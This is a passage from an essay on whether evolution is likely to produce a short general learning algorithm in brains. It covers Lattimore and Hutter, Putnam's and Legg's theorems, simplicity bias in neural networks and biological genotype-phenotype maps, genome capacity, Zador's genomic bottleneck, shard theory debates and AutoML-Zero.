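In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replace the uniform distribution with Solomonoff's, which makes problems with shorter descriptions more likely. They prove that at least one algorithm then has an expected error below one half on yes-or-no problems. Suppose every answer in the training data is "yes" and only a few cases remain. The function that always returns "yes" has a short description however many cases there are, so its probability stays above some fixed value. Any other function that fits the training data returns "no" for at least one remaining case. Specifying such a function takes more and more bits as the number of cases grows,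 so its probability shrinks towards zero. With enough cases, a learner that answers "yes" to the remaining ones therefore has an expected error below one half, provided it does no worse than chance on all other problems.

The advantage may be tiny, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". They prove a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training data. If the list of n cases is simple and a small random fraction θ of them is used for training, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most roughly 2K/(θn), where K is the complexity of the true function. With a million cases, a tenth of them for training and a function of 1,000 bits, the limit is 2 per cent. For a function with no pattern, K is about a million and the formula gives 2,000 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

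The training data have to be a fair sample. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the learner has to label the sixteen four-bit strings, and the right answer is always the string's first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0", and that rule is wrong for the other eight. A young animal doesn't get a random sample of the world either, because it sees only one nest, one season and one set of neighbours.

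No computer can run Lattimore and Hutter's learner, because finding the simplest function requires computing K, which is uncomputable. They suggest that ordinary compression programs could approximate K.

Wolpert answers that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior, so their theorem is consistent with his. They agree that they assume a bias, but they call it universal because it does not favour one kind of structured problem over another. Whether that is true depends on the reference language. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues similarly about learning theory in general that theorists can show that a method does well relative to chosen assumptions, but no set of assumptions has an absolute justification.

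This matters a great deal to a philosopher who wants to justify induction without assumptions, but much less for explaining how brains evolved. Animals whose biases suited their surroundings left more descendants, whether or not anyone could have justified those biases in advance. The evolutionary argument depends instead on whether the problems animals face do in fact share enough structure for one short learner's bias to suit many of them.

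### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to set out a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam’s Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine. Such a machine should eventually pick up every pattern that a computer can generate, and a computer should be able to run it. Putnam proved that no machine meets both conditions.

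A simple version of the proof starts with any computable predictor that gives a probability to each possible next bit.

1. Run the predictor before it has seen anything, and choose as the first bit one to which it gives a probability of one half or less.
2. Run it again on that first bit, and choose the second bit in the same way.
3. Continue forever.

A computer can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence.

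Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it. Anyone who uses computable approximations to it has to decide when to stop improving an approximation and make a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if they use a computable rule to decide, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

The same is true of any brain that a computer could simulate, whether it contains one general learner or a thousand modules. So Putnam's result, like the no-free-lunch theorems, gives no reason to prefer either view of the mind.

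### Legg's theorem

Putnam's argument leaves open how complicated the unlearnable pattern has to be. If it were always very complicated, it would never matter to an animal. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), shows that for every predictor there is an unlearnable pattern not much more complicated than the predictor itself.

Legg's predictors are programs that read the bits so far and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and Legg allows it unlimited time and data. One very simple predictor first guesses 0, then repeats the last bit it saw. It never learns the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of its guess.

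| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010..., on which the predictor is wrong at every step. "Alternate" is about as simple a rule as "repeat".

A predictor that guesses the opposite of the last bit, starting with 1, gets this whole sequence right. But it is wrong at every step on 000000..., which the first predictor gets entirely right. A slightly longer program can combine the two by following whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far, and repeating the last bit when they are tied. It learns each sequence after at most one mistake. But it is wrong at every step on 11001100..., which takes a slightly longer description than the other two.

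In general, a program for the bad sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short routine that runs it and reverses each guess. If the routine takes c bits, the predictor is p and the bad sequence is ω, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Legg's main theorem follows in a few lines.

1. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less.
2. It cannot learn ω, so the complexity of ω must be greater than n.
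3. The complexity of ω is at most K(p) + c.
4. So K(p) is greater than n − c.

If c is 100 bits, for example, a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to 10,000 bits must be longer than 9,900 bits. The theorem also holds for predictors that sometimes guess at random, because the routine can choose whichever bit they are less likely to guess. Legg extends it to measures of complexity that take computing time into account, since reversing a guess takes almost no time.

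He concludes that only "very complex" algorithms can be powerful predictors. However, another of his results suggests that the complexity required is quite low. He proves that some predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. For n = 10,000, this is roughly 10,030 bits plus the constant, or little more than a kilobyte if the constant is small. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so a predictor that is one bit longer can learn the outputs of about twice as many programs.

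But this predictor is useless in practice. It stores a number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that produce endless output. At each step it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough bits, then finds the first one that fits the data and predicts its next bit. With n = 10,000, that means running about 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs. There is also no general way to find h. If a short program could compute h from n, the predictor would not need to store it and would be far shorter than Legg's minimum allows.

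### Simple learners and complicated patterns

Legg's minimum applies to a predictor that learns *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that learns only some of them can be much simpler than the sequences it learns. Legg's proof of this uses a long random string followed by endless 0s. The sequence is as complex as the string, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the string ends.

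That example seems like a trick, because the complicated part is over before the predictor succeeds. A better one, which Legg also mentions, is a random string, say a million bits long, that repeats forever. A short program that looks for repetition will do no better than chance the first time through, but soon after the string starts again it will predict every bit. The program might be only a few hundred bits long, but what it has learned takes a million bits to write down. According to the universal learner hypothesis, people are similar in that a simple procedure becomes a complicated mind by taking in a complicated world.

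The theorems therefore show that no computable learner, however long, can learn every computable pattern, and that none much shorter than n bits can learn every pattern of complexity up to n. They do not rule out a short learner that can learn most of the patterns in a structured world, including some far more complex than itself.

Humans don't come close to Legg's standard either. A few lines of code can generate a stream of digits that nobody could learn to predict by watching it, however long they watched. Legg's theorem therefore does not set a high minimum for the complexity of the human learning process.

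The source of the patterns that defeat a learner also matters. The weather does not depend on what an animal expects, so it has no particular tendency to do the opposite, though a rival or predator might have one. A hare that always dodges to the same side is easy for a fox to catch, so an animal may need some defence against opponents that learn its habits. But an opponent can produce the full diagonal sequence only if it can anticipate every guess.

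These proofs do not contradict the second step of the argument, but they also do not show that any short learner is fast enough, or needs little enough data, to keep an animal alive. More proofs may not help much. Legg argues that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical study of predictors runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any formal system can prove. Natural selection and engineers can get around this limit by trying learners out, and whether a short learner's bias suits the real world is an empirical question.

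### Real data and general-purpose networks

Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, first checked whether real data resemble the random data assumed in the no-free-lunch theorems. They compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it, but only to 837 megabytes when they shuffled the data first. A large set of speech recordings compressed to 8.4 gigabytes, or 9.7 after shuffling. The probability that uniformly random data would compress as well as the reviews did is below one in 10^1,292,913,987.

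A learner designed for one kind of structure can exploit another. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. They then trained a convolutional network, which is designed to recognise images, to classify the rows. Such a network has a built-in bias towards patterns among neighbouring pixels. This bias didn't help here because the columns were in no spatial order, but the network still performed well. The trained networks could also be compressed to a small size, and a theorem that limits a network's error according to its compressed size accounted for most of their performance.

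This is good evidence that a bias can be useful far from the problems engineers had in mind, but weaker evidence that a single design is the best choice everywhere. Goldblum and colleagues also combined two image networks, with a penalty that favoured the smaller one unless the larger one fitted the data better. On CIFAR-10, a fairly small photograph set, the smaller network alone scored 93.8 per cent and the larger one 72.0. On the much bigger ImageNet, they scored 69.8 and 81.1. The combination scored 93.9 and 81.1, matching the better network on both, although on a third set, CIFAR-100, it scored three points below the smaller network. The researchers present the combination as a single learner for all sample sizes, but it contains two complete networks and a way of choosing between them, so a defender of modules could also cite it as support.

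They also tested whether language models prefer simple sequences before any training. They used GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and measured the complexity of a string of bits as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Among 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, the average was 98.36. Strings from untrained versions of GPT-2 averaged 98.00, and strings from trained versions averaged between 46 and 61.

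The difference of 0.36 is tiny, though the samples were large enough to rule out chance. The average may hide a stronger preference, since patternless strings greatly outnumber the rest. In another test, with strings of only ten bits, untrained networks produced the most repetitive strings far more often than complicated ones. But this measure detects only repetition, so a string that lists the prime numbers would count as complicated. Most of the preference in the trained models came from their training text rather than from a bias they started with.

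### What happens when the bias is weaker

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They varied how strongly a network favours simple functions and measured how well it then learned. Their networks had ten layers and gave a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. To measure the preference for simple functions before training, they set the weights at random 100 million times and checked which functions resulted. They weakened this preference by drawing the weights from a wider range.

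They then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any training set of this size perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors on simple target functions than networks with the weak one, but both did badly on very complicated targets.

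Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That was not enough to favor simple functions overall, because there are so many more complicated ones. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is close to what they found for the strong bias. If each has a probability of 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ instead, the total probability of each level grows as 2⁰·¹ᴷ. A network is then 1,024 times as likely to compute some function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20.

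Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs. Networks with weights from a wider range made more errors on new images. The researchers could not repeat the full analysis on these larger problems, so they relied on the similarity between these results and those from the smaller problem.

The experiment has mixed implications for the argument about evolution. It suggests that a useful bias can take little information to specify, since a single number, the range of the initial weights, made most of the difference. With another common type of artificial neuron, even that number hardly mattered. But a network with the wrong range learns much worse and takes no more bits to describe than one with the right range, so a search that favours short designs would find both, and only testing could distinguish them.

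Mingard and colleagues also separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why some generalise better than others. They think the bias towards simplicity answers the first. Their experiment provides much less evidence about the second, which may be the one that matters for an animal that has to learn from a few examples.

### One bias among many

Sterkenburg objects to further concluding from this work that a network's simplicity bias is universal. Mingard and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated phrases, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. They also suggested that there may be fruitful links with Solomonoff's universal theory. Sterkenburg thinks they found a particular bias that matches one kind of compression. Every predictor favours whatever is short in some description language, so favouring short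 descriptions in one language does not make a network's bias universal. He recommends asking which kinds of data the bias suits and which it does not.

Mingard and colleagues report that other measures of complexity give similar results, so their finding does not depend on the details of Lempel–Ziv. But every computable measure misses some simple patterns, and the networks may miss them too.

Transformers, the most widely used general-purpose networks, are an example. Goldblum and colleagues note that a standard transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many short algorithms. They cite experiments in which transformers failed on simple recursive problems, in which a procedure has to call itself, or learned shortcuts that failed on new cases. Letting a model write out intermediate steps gives it more computation, but it can still work with only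 a finite amount of text.

The argument from simplicity does not need a universal bias, and the experiments with networks make it more plausible that short learners with suitable biases exist. But engineers found these networks by trying many designs over several decades, and the networks' code is short partly because it relies on libraries. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image-recognition network, close to the best of its time, that fits into 280 characters of code, but the code uses PyTorch, a library that supplies the basic operations of neural networks.

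## Evidence from genomes and from models of evolution

The third step of the argument from simplicity is that evolution's search favours short specifications, as a search by coin tosses does. Mutation, however, changes letters of DNA rather than specifications of learners. Development, the process by which a fertilised egg becomes an animal, then turns the changed DNA into a changed body or brain. Biologists call an organism's genes its genotype and the traits they produce its phenotype. If simple traits arise more often than complicated ones, the reason must be how development maps genotypes to phenotypes.

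### Why mutations can favour simple traits

Biomorphs, which the biologist Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate natural selection, are an easy example. A biomorph is a stick figure that a computer draws from nine whole numbers, which serve as its genes. The ninth number sets how many times the figure branches, and the other eight set the directions and lengths of the lines. If the ninth number is 1, the program draws a single vertical line. Only one of the other eight numbers affects that line, so the remaining seven can each take any of their seven possible values without changing it. At least 7⁷, or 823,543, genotypes therefore produce the same line.

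Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, examined all 46,118,408 genotypes in a fixed range. These genotypes drew about ten million different figures, of which about nine million had only two genotypes each. A random genotype is over 400,000 times as likely to draw a single line as to draw any particular one of those nine million figures. Hutter's derivation of the simplicity prior works the same way, because a short program leaves more of a fixed-length string free to vary.

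Biologists have found this pattern in many other systems. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) lists an exponential bias towards simple phenotypes among the properties that most well-studied maps from genotype to phenotype share. It suggests that these properties may all come from positions in the genotype that have no effect on the phenotype.

### A ceiling on complicated traits

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a general limit on how often a complicated output can arise. Let f be a computable map, such as a model of development, and let n be the size of its inputs. A short program that already contains f and n can try every input and list each output x with its probability P(x). A standard coding method then gives each output a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so that common outputs get short codewords.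 Anyone with the program can recover x from its codeword, so the codeword is a description of x. The shortest description can be no longer than this, apart from a constant c:

K(x|f, n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + c

Rearranging gives the limit on probability:

P(x) ≤ 2^(c − K(x|f, n))

For example, if one in 1,024 inputs produces an output, that output can be described in about 10 bits plus the constant, given the map. An output that needs far more bits must come from a smaller fraction of inputs.

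No one can compute K, so Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃ from a compression method, and write the limit as P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b). The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. The constant a mostly corrects the scale of K̃. For example, RNA strands of 55 letters can fold into about 10¹³ shapes, which about 43 bits are enough to number. The compression method assigns the most complicated shapes about 135 bits, so they set a to 43/135, or 0.32.

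The formula works only if there are many outputs and many more inputs than outputs, the map is not linear, and the map does not produce many outputs that merely look random, like the digits of π. The map must also be simple compared with its outputs. Dingle and colleagues tested this last condition by filling a 32-by-32 table with random choices of +1 and −1, multiplying strings of 32 bits by it, and recording only whether each number in the result was negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rest. Which outputs were common often depended on the 1,024 arbitrary entries in the table. When they built the table from one simple row, shifted by one step for each new row, the common outputs were simple.

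An animal's development may be too complicated to meet this last condition. It has accumulated machinery over hundreds of millions of years, so a change that would take many bits to describe from scratch may require only a small adjustment to a gene that already controls the relevant tissue. The version of the limit with K(x|f, n) still holds in that case, but it measures complexity relative to development, which acts as evolution's reference language. It doesn't show whether a general learner has a short description in that language.

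The formula also gives only an upper bound on an output's probability. For a universal computer fed random bits, the 2⁻ᴸ weighting gives a lower bound too, because an output with a short program arises at least as often as that program does. Dingle and colleagues found no such lower bound for the maps they studied, and many simple outputs were rare. Most random inputs lead to outputs with probabilities near the upper bound, but a particular simple output may not be among them. The argument that evolution's blind search probably finds a short general learner depends on a lower bound, because an upper bound only makes complicated alternatives unlikely to arise in one jump.

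### RNA, protein complexes and a yeast cell

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, looked for the bias in three biological systems. They began with proteins that join into larger complexes, and measured the complexity of each by the number of different surfaces its parts need to stick together. A ring of six identical proteins needs only two, because the same pair of matching surfaces joins each protein to the next. Among more than 34,000 known complexes, the most common arrangements of six proteins needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetrical.

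Symmetrical complexes might be common because they work better or because mutation produces them more often. To separate these effects, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together at their edges. They gave every shape made of 16 tiles the same fitness, so selection could not favour the symmetrical ones among them. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but these 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. The frequency of each shape also closely matched how often it came up in a random sample of 100 million genotypes.

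The tile simulations and the protein data show a similar relation between frequency and complexity. Johnston and colleagues think this makes biased mutation the main explanation for symmetry in real proteins, though they grant that the match is probably this close partly by chance. The simulations show that the bias can produce the pattern, but they do not measure how much selection contributed in actual cells.

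The evidence from RNA is more direct, because a computer can predict quite accurately how a strand of RNA will fold. Strands of 30 letters can form about 3 million patterns of bonds, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them. The frequency of each of these patterns in nature correlates at 0.71 with its frequency among random strands. For strands of 100 letters, with the shapes described only in outline, the correlation is 0.92. Martin and colleagues cite the case of natural RNA strands of 126 letters, which have only 68 of about 10¹² possible outline shapes. All 68 are among the 96 shapes that random strands form most often. Each natural molecule does a job in the cell, so selection must have kept it, but selection acted on a tiny set of shapes that mutation readily produces.

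The last system was a mathematical model of how yeast cells control their division, with 60 equations and 156 adjustable quantities. Johnston and colleagues set these quantities at random five million times and recorded how the level of one key protein complex rose and fell. Simple patterns were exponentially more common than complicated ones, and the pattern in real yeast was both the simplest and the most common. Because this phenotype is a process that unfolds in time, it is a little more like a learning procedure than a folded molecule is. But they varied each quantity only from a quarter of its real yeast value to twice the real value, so all the samples were variations on a working yeast cell. This makes it less surprising that the yeast's own pattern came up often.

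### When the commoner form beats the fitter one

In the tile simulations all the competing shapes were equally fit. Martin and colleagues used biomorphs to test what happens when the form that arises less often by mutation is fitter. They started a population of 500 on one figure and made only two other figures viable, both fitter than the first. At the mutation rate they chose, the fitter of the two would arise about once in 11,700 generations and the other about once in 230. In most runs the less fit figure had taken over before the fitter one first appeared, and a larger fitness advantage would not have made the fitter one appear sooner.

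Selection can quickly make up for a difference in how often two designs arise, but only if both exist. Mutation bias can decide the outcome by keeping one from appearing in time. In this simulation, the figure that took over could not turn into the fitter one by a single mutation, so the population was likely to keep the less fit figure.

However, the simulation followed only the first change, and brains have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Johnston and colleagues' *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) predicts that later forms should be more complicated than earlier ones, because rarer variants have had time to arise and some of them work better. It also agrees that asymmetry may have a functional advantage in nervous systems. Selection can therefore push a brain away from the simplest form that mutation produces.

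Even without selection, most new traits need not be simple. A particular complicated biomorph is rarer than a particular simple one, but there are vastly more complicated biomorphs, and Martin and colleagues found that random mutations produce biomorphs across a wide range of complexity. The starting point also matters. A single mutation could not reach 99.997 per cent of the other biomorphs, however simple they were, even from one that could change into more forms than most. A lineage that already has a brain full of specialised circuits may likewise be many mutations away from a simple general learner.

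### From shapes to learners

None of these systems learns. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* reports that researchers have also found simplicity bias in differential equations, finite-state machines (very simple computers) and neural networks, but the outputs in those cases are patterns or fixed functions. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) comes closer to learning because it studies computer programs that evolve by mutation. The phenotype is the function that a program computes from yes-or-no inputs, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), the input is a neural network's weights and the output is the function the network computes. For a learning algorithm, the phenotype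 would have to be the way a system changes its functions in response to data.

No theory settles whether learners would behave like these simpler systems. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias. Johnston and colleagues give two reasons for caution that apply to brains. When many genes affect a trait, mutations may change it about equally in all directions, and the bias may be weak. They also leave open how the bias works when getting from a short description to the finished product takes a long computation, as it does when a brain grows. They say that questions about whether the bias appears in brain evolution "rank among the greatest scientific challenges of our time".

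If the bias extends to brains, it could also support the case for evolved modularity. Johnston and colleagues point out that a simple part tends to survive mutation unchanged, so it can acquire an additional function without losing its original one. They suggest that a bias towards simple parts may therefore help evolution build modular organisms. They are discussing parts such as proteins, not mental faculties, but the same reasoning would apply to a brain made of many simple specialised circuits. Experiments that evolve learning rules in computers are a more direct test, because the learner itself mutates.

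### How much a genome can hold

The size of the genome limits how complicated the whole initial system can be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds at most 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. A list of them would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each one, which takes about 36 bits because there are roughly 86 billion neurons. Even without connection strengths, the list would be 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits long, almost 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

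The genome therefore cannot contain a list of every connection (a wiring list), but it can contain rules for wiring. For example, a rule might make cells of one type grow branches towards a certain chemical and connect to any cells of another type they meet there. This rule takes the same number of bits whether it produces a thousand connections or a billion. The table compares the wiring list with two compact kinds of innate structure. The numbers in the last two rows are illustrative.

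| What the genome would specify | Calculation | Bits | Compared with the genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target of every synapse | 10¹⁴ × 36 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | About 580,000 times as much |
| How each of 1,000 cell types connects to every type | 1,000 × 1,000 × 8 | 8 million | 0.13 per cent |
| 1,000 mental modules of 1,000 bits each | 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 million | 0.016 per cent |

Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain's wiring, but even one per cent of its capacity would be 62 million bits, enough for 62,000 such modules at 1,000 bits each. The genome's size therefore rules out very little of what believers in evolved modularity claim.

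Genes cannot specify 10¹⁵ independent bits, which is perhaps how much an adult brain can store in its synapses. Some writers conclude that almost everything in the brain must come from learning, but the number of synapses does not determine how much information it takes to describe their arrangement. A small program can print an enormous orderly pattern, and a brain that repeats the same circuit millions of times has a short description even if it has learned nothing. Some of the wiring may also be random, in which case it comes from neither genes nor experience. An adult's knowledge of French or plumbing came from learning, but the comparison does not show how much a newborn's brain can already do.

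### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, uses the same mismatch to argue for innate structure. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring encoded in the genome, and that learning mainly builds on it. Since the genome cannot list the connections, evolution has had to compress them into rules. He calls this compression the genomic bottleneck.

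Zador's main evidence is how little time animals have to learn. Engineers used more than ten million labelled examples to train one system that answers questions about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many. Zador accepts that unlabelled experience is plentiful and that animals may have evolved a powerful way to learn from it. Language models have since learned a great deal from unlabelled text, which weakens his argument about labels. But learning without labels still takes time, and he points out that spiders are born ready to hunt and that squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months of birth.

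An experiment on deer mice suits his purpose better because it controls for upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and layout. Young raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Genes must account for the difference, although the experiment does not show how. The genes might encode a plan of the burrow or adjust something simpler, such as how long a mouse keeps digging before it turns.

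Zador also explains why selection would favour such instincts. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while its rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to reach the same adult level. More of the first species will survive the first month, and they can breed sooner. Selection favours learning only if it leads to better adult performance, for instance because conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. The advantage of performing well from birth conflicts with an assumption behind the argument from simplicity, that a general learner and a set of modules would serve an animal equally well. A general learner may have to be considerably better in adulthood to make up for performing worse early in life.

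In many of Zador's examples, innate and learned parts work together. Rats map their surroundings using cells in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Young rats form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems innate, though each map depends on the place. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn to recognise individuals. Cannell could accept both examples, since he allows a rough initial architecture and a small library of innate circuits, but he and Zador disagree about how large that library is.

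How far this applies to humans is less clear. Zador calls us an outlier because we spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. He also argues that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle missing from a mouse's, and that our species is only a few hundred thousand years old. Language and reasoning may therefore have been fairly easy to add to what mammals already had. This helps the case for a universal learner, since selection had little time to build many complicated new modules. But it applies only to what is new in humans, and the older parts of the brain that we share with mice could still contain a great deal of specialised structure.

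Zador describes the bottleneck as a regulariser, which in machine learning means a constraint that stops a system from fitting accidental details. A genome too small to specify each connection has to use rules that cover many at once, and such rules may carry over better to new situations. This would favour compact designs even if mutation did not. However, a genome could be compact in two ways. It could encode a simple learning procedure and leave the rest to experience, or it could encode short rules that build circuits ready for use at birth.

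Researchers can use artificial networks to tell these apart. They can train a large network, compress its connections into a much smaller set of rules, and build a fresh network from those rules. If the new network performs well before any training, a small genome can hold a great deal of innate ability, which would support Zador's view more than Cannell's. If it also learns unfamiliar tasks faster than a random network, the compressed rules provide a good starting point for learning too. But neither result would show that evolution prefers a simple learning procedure, because the same procedure trains the network throughout.

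### Can genes refer to learned concepts?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that there are some kinds of things the genome cannot encode, however much information it can hold. Turner and Pope developed shard theory, the view that human values grow out of fairly crude reward circuits through learning. Suppose engineers want to make an AI care about trees. Some part of its network will represent trees after training, but the engineers cannot know beforehand which part. Turner thinks genes face the same difficulty. People learn the concept of death, and it probably forms in different neurons in different people, so the genome cannot include an instruction to connect the neurons for "death" to the circuits for fear.

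Turner applies this to many things that people seem to care about by nature, including status, power, family and being cheated. If genes cannot detect thoughts about these things, they cannot attach rewards to them directly. But they can attach rewards to signals from the senses, because those arrive at predictable places. For example, genes could build a detector for cute faces that takes its input from the retina. Turner concludes that the genome probably specifies something rather simple: a learning architecture, reward circuits and some settings for different brain regions.

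One objection is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone, so genes could connect a circuit to that place. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss that concept in a blind person, yet blind people care about others too. Turner put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events of this kind at about 3 per cent.

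Cannell, who otherwise agrees that the brain learns nearly everything, thinks evolution solved this problem with crude innate circuits that detect something that usually accompanies the right concept at a critical stage of learning. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays nearby, which is normally its mother. As the chick learns what its mother looks like, the learned concept replaces the crude detector. As expected, chicks that hatch near a person may follow the person instead. Cannell suggests that familiarity is a similar proxy for kinship. This would partly answer Cosmides and Tooby's point that nobody can learn from experience how much to help their relatives, though familiarity is at best a rough measure of relatedness.

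Turner accepts imprinting but does not count it as a counterexample, because the chick's detector responds to something visible. The difficult cases are ideas with no distinctive look or sound, such as being cheated. Turner considers the obvious candidates for a signal that would reliably indicate cheating and finds none of them plausible.

Another reply is that older regulatory systems, like the senses, are a predictable source of signals. These systems regulated hunger, injury, mating and danger long before animals had a cortex. They still send signals about the state of the body to the newer parts of the brain, which learn to predict them. When somebody sees a stranger with a knife and feels a bodily alarm, the learned concept of a dangerous person becomes linked to that alarm without any gene having to locate the concept. Turner agrees that some of this probably happens but doubts that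 it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

Both sides think that genes influence learned values through signals the genes can reach, but they disagree about how much those signals can achieve. Turner's argument is convincing against the idea that a gene wires up one particular learned concept. It is weaker evidence that the innate system is short, because it restricts the form of the innate information more than its amount. A genome could specify thousands of separate detectors for sights, smells, voices and bodily states, each with its own reward and schedule for switching on. Byrnes, who thinks the reward circuits are intricate, guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

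### What heritability can show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks the argument about inaccessible concepts misunderstands evolution. Genetic variants build slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work better spread. This process does not require a mechanism for locating the finished trait in the adult. Miller says that if such a mechanism were necessary, genes could not build a spine or a retina either.

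Turner answers that this confuses evolution with development. Selection can favour people who avoid death, but Turner claims that the favoured genes cannot build a circuit in a growing brain that responds only to thoughts of death. The comparison with the retina is also flawed, because a retina forms in much the same way in everyone, with its parts in predictable positions, whereas the concept of money depends on whether a child grows up with money.

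Miller's other argument comes from behaviour genetics. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic variation. Miller cites an analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, that found an average heritability of 49 per cent. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, which Miller thinks is hard to reconcile with a theory in which genes set up a few rewards and people learn the rest from experience. He also cites brain-imaging studies in which genetic differences affect the cortex as well as the older regions beneath it.

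These findings show that genes influence adult values, which Pope and Turner never denied. Pope guesses that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait. But a gene can affect a value very indirectly. Playing basketball is probably heritable because height is, even though the genome doesn't contain the rules of the game. Mathematical ability is also heritable, although our ancestors did no algebra. Small genetic differences in how fast a brain region learns, or in how rewarding someone finds company or novelty, could produce large differences in what people end up believing.

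Byrnes expects heritability to rise with age for this reason. A child whose innate rewards would make a certain political outlook appealing may never come across it at home. By middle age, the same person has encountered many more people and ideas and has had time to settle on the ones that suit them. Byrnes accepts that the cortex's large-scale wiring is innate. An image-recognition network also has a fixed arrangement of layers before training, but all its information about images still has to be learned.

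Heritability is also the wrong measure for the dispute about simple learners, because it concerns differences between people, while the dispute is about what they have in common. If every human had the same genes for a complicated language module, the heritability of having the module would be zero, because those genes wouldn't vary. A short general learner with one adjustable setting could make dozens of traits highly heritable if the setting varied from person to person and affected all of those traits.

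## Experiments in which computers search for learning algorithms

In some experiments, a computer generates many candidate learning procedures, tests them on a set of tasks and keeps the ones that do best. The results are the closest thing we have to a sample from the space of learning algorithms. Random sampling measures how rare good learners are, and repeated mutation and selection can show which learners an evolving population can reach.

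### Programs built from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project, put fewer restrictions on its candidates than most such searches. It allowed 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding numbers, taking a sine and multiplying matrices. It excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Each candidate is a program with three parts that share a small memory. Setup runs once at the start. Predict takes an example, such as a picture, and outputs a guess. Learn then receives the right answer and can change anything in the memory. After training, the computer scores the program by running Predict, without Learn, on new examples.

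To measure how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues first generated programs at random and counted those that could learn a simple linear relation between eight inputs and an output better than a standard method. About one program in 10⁷ could, and on some similar tasks as few as one in 10¹² could. In a search that picks programs by tossing coins, these rates correspond to specifications of about 23 and 40 bits.

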